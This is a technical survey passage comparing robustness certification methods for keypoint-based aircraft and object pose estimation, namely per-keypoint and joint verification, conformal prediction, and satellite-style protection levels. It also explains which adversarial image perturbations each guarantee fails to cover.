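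### Certifying each keypoint separately

Luo and colleagues certified a system that estimates the pose of a parked airliner from an overhead photograph. A network detects 23 keypoints on the aircraft, and PnP fits the pose by least squares. The certification works like this:

1. Choose the set of images. Start with a photograph X₀, make a few altered versions X₁ to Xₘ, and include every blend of them:

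$$
X=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\omega_iX_i,\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=0}^{m}\omega_i=1 .
$$

2. Choose the allowed pose error. The basic tolerance is 10 degrees about each axis, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third, presumably depth.
3. Convert it into allowed keypoint errors. Sensitivity analysis gives a matrix M that turns small keypoint errors e into a pose error Me. Every component of Me has to stay within its tolerance.
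4. Give each keypoint its own limits. If bⱼ is the limit on the j-th keypoint coordinate and Tᵢ the tolerance for the i-th pose number, the limits must satisfy

$$
\sum_j |M_{ij}|\,b_j\le T_i\quad\text{for all six } i,
$$

   which allows for the worst case, in which all the errors push the pose the same way. An optimiser makes the limits as large as this permits.

5. Check that every keypoint stays within its limits for every image in the set.

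The last step becomes a classification problem. For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap that scores every pixel, and the highest-scoring pixel is the detected keypoint. If a keypoint may be off by 3 pixels, the method divides its heatmap into patches 7 pixels wide, with one centred on the true position, and averages the scores in each. A 64×64 heatmap then has about 100 patches to compare instead of 4,096 pixels. Each patch acts as a class, and the verifier checks that the correct one always has the highest average. Existing verifiers can do this because they already check that a classifier always scores the correct class highest.

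Luo and colleagues tested 200 photographs with two networks that take reduced images. The table gives the average time per photograph and the share they could certify among photographs with an acceptable pose before any change.

| Change to the image | Network input | Certified at basic tolerance | Certified at 1.5 times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to four vehicles or people beside the aircraft | 64×64 | 55–56% (38–73 s) | 86–89% (12–23 s) |
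| Two to four vehicles or people overlapping the aircraft | 64×64 | 28–42% (82–109 s) | 50–74% (31–60 s) |
| Brightness, up to 2 grey levels | 64×64 | 56% (223 s) | 89% (65 s) |
| Contrast, up to 1% | 64×64 | 56% (176 s) | 87% (49 s) |
| 3×3-pixel blocks beside the aircraft | 256×256 | not given | 93.5% (314 s) |
| 3×3-pixel blocks on keypoints | 256×256 | not given | 94.0% (1,572 s) |

The larger network is a ResNet-18 with about 12 million weights, 18 times as many as the smaller one. Its higher shares don't show that it is more robust, because it was evaluated on different and probably milder changes. Certification is also too slow for live video, since one photograph can take 26 minutes and each frame would need its own certificate.

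### What these certificates leave out

A set of blends with four altered versions has only four free numbers, whereas a pixel-level attacker can change all 12,288 values in a 64×64 colour image. The brightness certificate covers adding the same amount, up to 2 levels, to every value, but not adding 2 to some values and subtracting 2 from others, as a gradient-sign attack with ε = 2 would. Luo and colleagues chose blends because they consider independent pixel changes a poor model of weather, lighting or dirt on the lens.

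The certificates for objects are just as specific. They cover particular vehicles and people in particular places, at any degree of fading. They do not cover one of those vehicles moved a metre to the left, or a printed pattern that an attacker has optimised.

The basic tolerance is also generous, since a pose could be 20 m off in depth and still meet it. By comparison, the ADD limit would be about 7.4 m, because the 3D model is of a Boeing 777-300ER, which is about 74 m long.

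Two approximations weaken the proof. One is that the matrix M is exact only for very small errors. To test the effect, Luo and colleagues moved every keypoint to its limit in random directions and solved for the pose. About 0.1% of the poses exceeded the basic tolerance, and 0.34% exceeded the looser one. They therefore describe a certified pose as robust "with high probability".

The other approximation is averaging over patches, which matches the network's real output only if each heatmap has a single, symmetric peak. Luo and colleagues found that this was mostly true for ordinary photographs and those with added objects. An attack might create a narrow false peak that moves the detected keypoint but barely changes the average of the patch containing the peak.

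### The cost of separate limits

Suppose the estimated sideways position depends only on the average shift of the 23 keypoints, and that an average shift of 3 pixels is acceptable. If each keypoint has the same separate limit, that limit can be at most 3 pixels, because all the keypoints could shift in the same direction. If one keypoint is off by 10 pixels and the rest are right, the average shifts by only 0.4 pixels, but the method still does not certify the image.

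Luo and colleagues measured how restrictive the separate limits are by generating random pose errors within the basic tolerance and calculating how far each would move the keypoints. Only about 3 in 100,000 of these acceptable errors met all the limits.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) gives a small example with two keypoints in a 3×3 image. The joint condition permits 30 of the 81 combinations of keypoint positions, while separate limits permit only three.

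### Verifying the keypoints together

Luo and Liu's method keeps the joint condition on Me and drops the separate limits and the patches. It first computes a region that contains every set of heatmaps the network could produce from the blended images. It then searches this region for heatmaps whose peaks break the joint condition, using a mixed-integer program, which is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

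If the program has no solution, no image in the set can cause a violation. If it has one, the result is "unknown", because the region also contains heatmaps that no image in the set would produce.

The network produces 23 heatmaps of 64×64 pixels, so a full search would involve 94,208 yes-or-no variables, one for each pixel where a peak could be. To shrink the search, the method removes every pixel whose highest possible score is below another pixel's lowest. This leaves about 50 variables on average when four objects are beside the aircraft and about 800 when four objects overlap it.

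The table compares the two methods on photographs with one added object beside the aircraft. The last column gives the share of photographs for which none of 100 random blends caused a violation.

| Tolerance (rotation; translation) | Certified separately | Certified jointly | No failure in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4 m, 4 m, 20 m | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 5°; 2 m, 2 m, 10 m | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
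| 2°; 0.8 m, 0.8 m, 4 m | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| 1°; 0.4 m, 0.4 m, 2 m | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |

Halving the tolerance made the separate method useless but hardly affected the joint one. However, for an aircraft 74 m long, only the two strictest tolerances would ensure that a pose passes the ADD test, and the joint method certified far fewer photographs at those tolerances.

At the strictest tolerance, random testing found no failure in 88.7% of photographs, but Luo and Liu could certify only 10.3%. The true share of photographs without a failure lies between the two, probably close to the higher figure, because a blend of two images has one free number and 100 random samples cover its range well. The same number of samples would reveal almost nothing about a pixel-level attack. Luo and Liu also attribute the gap to the oversized region.

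Both methods did worse when objects overlapped the aircraft. At the basic tolerance, the joint method's share fell from 95.4% with one object to 51.6% with four, and the separate method's fell from 50.0% to 31.0%. The joint method also took longer in these cases, averaging 231 seconds with four objects compared with 66.

Luo and Liu prove that their method is sound for keypoints, but they still rely on the linear approximation to get from keypoints to pose. The approximation holds only for small keypoint errors, and it may even be less accurate here because the joint condition permits large errors that cancel one another in the linear formula. They do not report solving for the pose to check this.

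### Regions that contain the true pose with a chosen probability

Conformal prediction doesn't analyse the network at all. It measures the network's errors on images with known answers and uses them to put a margin around each new prediction. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied it to keypoints and then to poses:

1. Run the network on n calibration images that it did not see in training. For each keypoint k, note the most likely pixel q_k and the probability p_k that the network gives it.
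2. Compare these pixels with the true keypoints y_k and give each image the score

$$
s=\max_k\,p_k\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert ,
$$

   which is high if the network is confidently wrong about even one keypoint.

3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold τ. For a 90% guarantee with 200 images, τ is the 181st smallest score.
4. In a new image, draw a disc of radius τ/p_k around each detected keypoint. A less confident detection gets a larger disc.

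If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The score is therefore no higher than τ with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%, and whenever it is, every true keypoint lies in its disc. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 200 images, the real rate typically differs from it by about two percentage points.

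Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the 90% applies to all the keypoints together. This matters for the pose because if each of eight keypoints had an independent 90% chance of lying in its disc, all eight would do so only 43% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) reports a similar effect. Its pose regions contained the true pose 30% to 45% less often than its keypoint regions contained the true keypoints.

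Yang and Pavone then collect every pose that projects all the keypoints into their discs. The true pose is in this set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their discs, so the set also has a 90% chance of containing it. They average poses sampled from the set to get a single estimate. They also compute an upper limit on how far any pose in the set is from that estimate, which bounds the rotation and translation errors.

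Yang and Pavone report that on LINEMOD Occlusion, the sets contained the true pose at about the guaranteed rate. When a set contained the true pose, the bounds were always larger than the actual errors. However, the bounds can be very loose. With large discs, the bound on the rotation error can reach 180 degrees, the largest possible error.

### Why an attack breaks the conformal guarantee

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test images together would not change their joint probability distribution. Yang and Pavone warn that exchangeability typically fails, even without an attacker, if the calibration images all come from one video, because neighbouring frames are so alike.

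An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a perturbation that raises the score. The attacked image can then score higher than all 200 calibration images, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies. The most harmful perturbations make the network confident in a false keypoint, because a high p_k shrinks the disc around it.

If the false keypoints are scattered, the set may be empty because no pose fits all the discs, and the system can then raise an alarm. But if the false keypoints agree on one wrong pose, as they do in the errors that defeat RANSAC, the set looks normal but leaves out the true pose.

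In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how often such silent failures happen without an attacker. They calibrated a spacecraft pose estimator on synthetic images and tested it on real ones. In up to 43.5% of the test images, the prediction set was non-empty but excluded the true pose.

Chenni and colleagues then used a neural network to make the synthetic calibration images look like the real ones while leaving the spacecraft's pose unchanged. This cut silent failures to at most 3.3% and restored the promised coverage for guarantees of 90% or less.

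A defender could calibrate on attacked images. The guarantee would then hold for new images attacked in the same way, but an attacker could switch to a method it doesn't cover. Attacked images would also produce larger errors in calibration, which would enlarge the discs and loosen the bounds.

### Protection levels from satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite already use a bound on undetected errors. A receiver usually picks up more satellites than it needs to work out its position, so it can check whether their signals agree. It also uses the extra signals to compute a protection level, a limit that the position error should be very unlikely to exceed without being detected. If the protection level is higher than the operation allows, the crew must rely on other instruments.

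*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to aircraft that estimate their pose from keypoints on a runway. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates and a pose has six parameters, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for detecting a fault.

For each keypoint that might be faulty, the method finds the direction of error that changes the pose most for the smallest visible disagreement. It then calculates how large an error in that direction could get before the consistency check would almost certainly detect it. The protection level for pose number j is

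$$
\mathrm{PL}_j=\Big(\max_S g_{S,j}\Big)\lambda+k\,\sigma_j .
$$

- S is the set of faulty keypoints. Bruvik and colleagues consider one faulty keypoint or, with at least five keypoints in total, up to two.
- g is the worst-case pose error per unit of disagreement, and λ is the largest disagreement that could plausibly escape the check.
- kσⱼ allows for ordinary noise in the keypoints.

The method's simulation tests used one pixel of random noise and no neural network. At 1 km from the runway, the bound on the error along the direction of approach fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to about 32 m with 20. This bound is the loosest because the direction of approach is roughly the camera's depth axis. At 2 km with four keypoints, the bound exceeded 700 m but dropped below 140 m when other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation.

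### Faults that move every keypoint

More keypoints help only while most of them are right. If an attack moves all the keypoints as a change of pose would, the estimated pose is wrong but the reprojection errors do not increase, so the consistency check does not detect the attack. With 20 keypoints, the system would still report a bound of about 32 m, however large the pose error was. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that the protection level would be infinite without any restriction on which keypoints can be faulty.

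Their restriction is reasonable if faults are accidental and independent. They assume that each keypoint has a fault in one image out of 10,000, so 20 simultaneous faults would have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰. But an adversarial perturbation can cause all 20 at once, so this calculation does not apply to attacks.

An attack on even one keypoint, such as disguising a corner of the runway, weakens the guarantee. The calculation limits the risk of a dangerous undetected error to one in 100,000, partly by assuming that faults are rare. With 20 keypoints, it allows about one fault in 400 to go undetected. If an attacker caused a fault in every image, the risk of an undetected fault would therefore be about 250 times the stated limit.

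### How the guarantees compare

None of these methods covers a perturbation like U6DA's, which can change every pixel and move every keypoint.

| Method | What it assumes | What it bounds | Attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keypoint certification (Luo and colleagues) | Small keypoint errors, and one symmetric peak per heatmap | Pose error for every image in a set of blends, with high probability | Small uniform changes in brightness or contrast, and chosen objects or blocks in fixed places |
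| Joint keypoint certification (Luo and Liu) | Small keypoint errors, for the step to the pose | Combined keypoint error for every image in the set, and the pose error approximately | The same uniform changes, and chosen objects in fixed places |
| Conformal pose sets (Yang and Pavone) | New images come from the same source as the calibration images | A set of poses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90% | Only attacks that the calibration images represent |
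| Protection levels (Bruvik and colleagues) | Known noise, and rare, independent faults in one or two keypoints | Pose error that could go undetected | Attacks confined to one or two keypoints, at a higher risk than stated |
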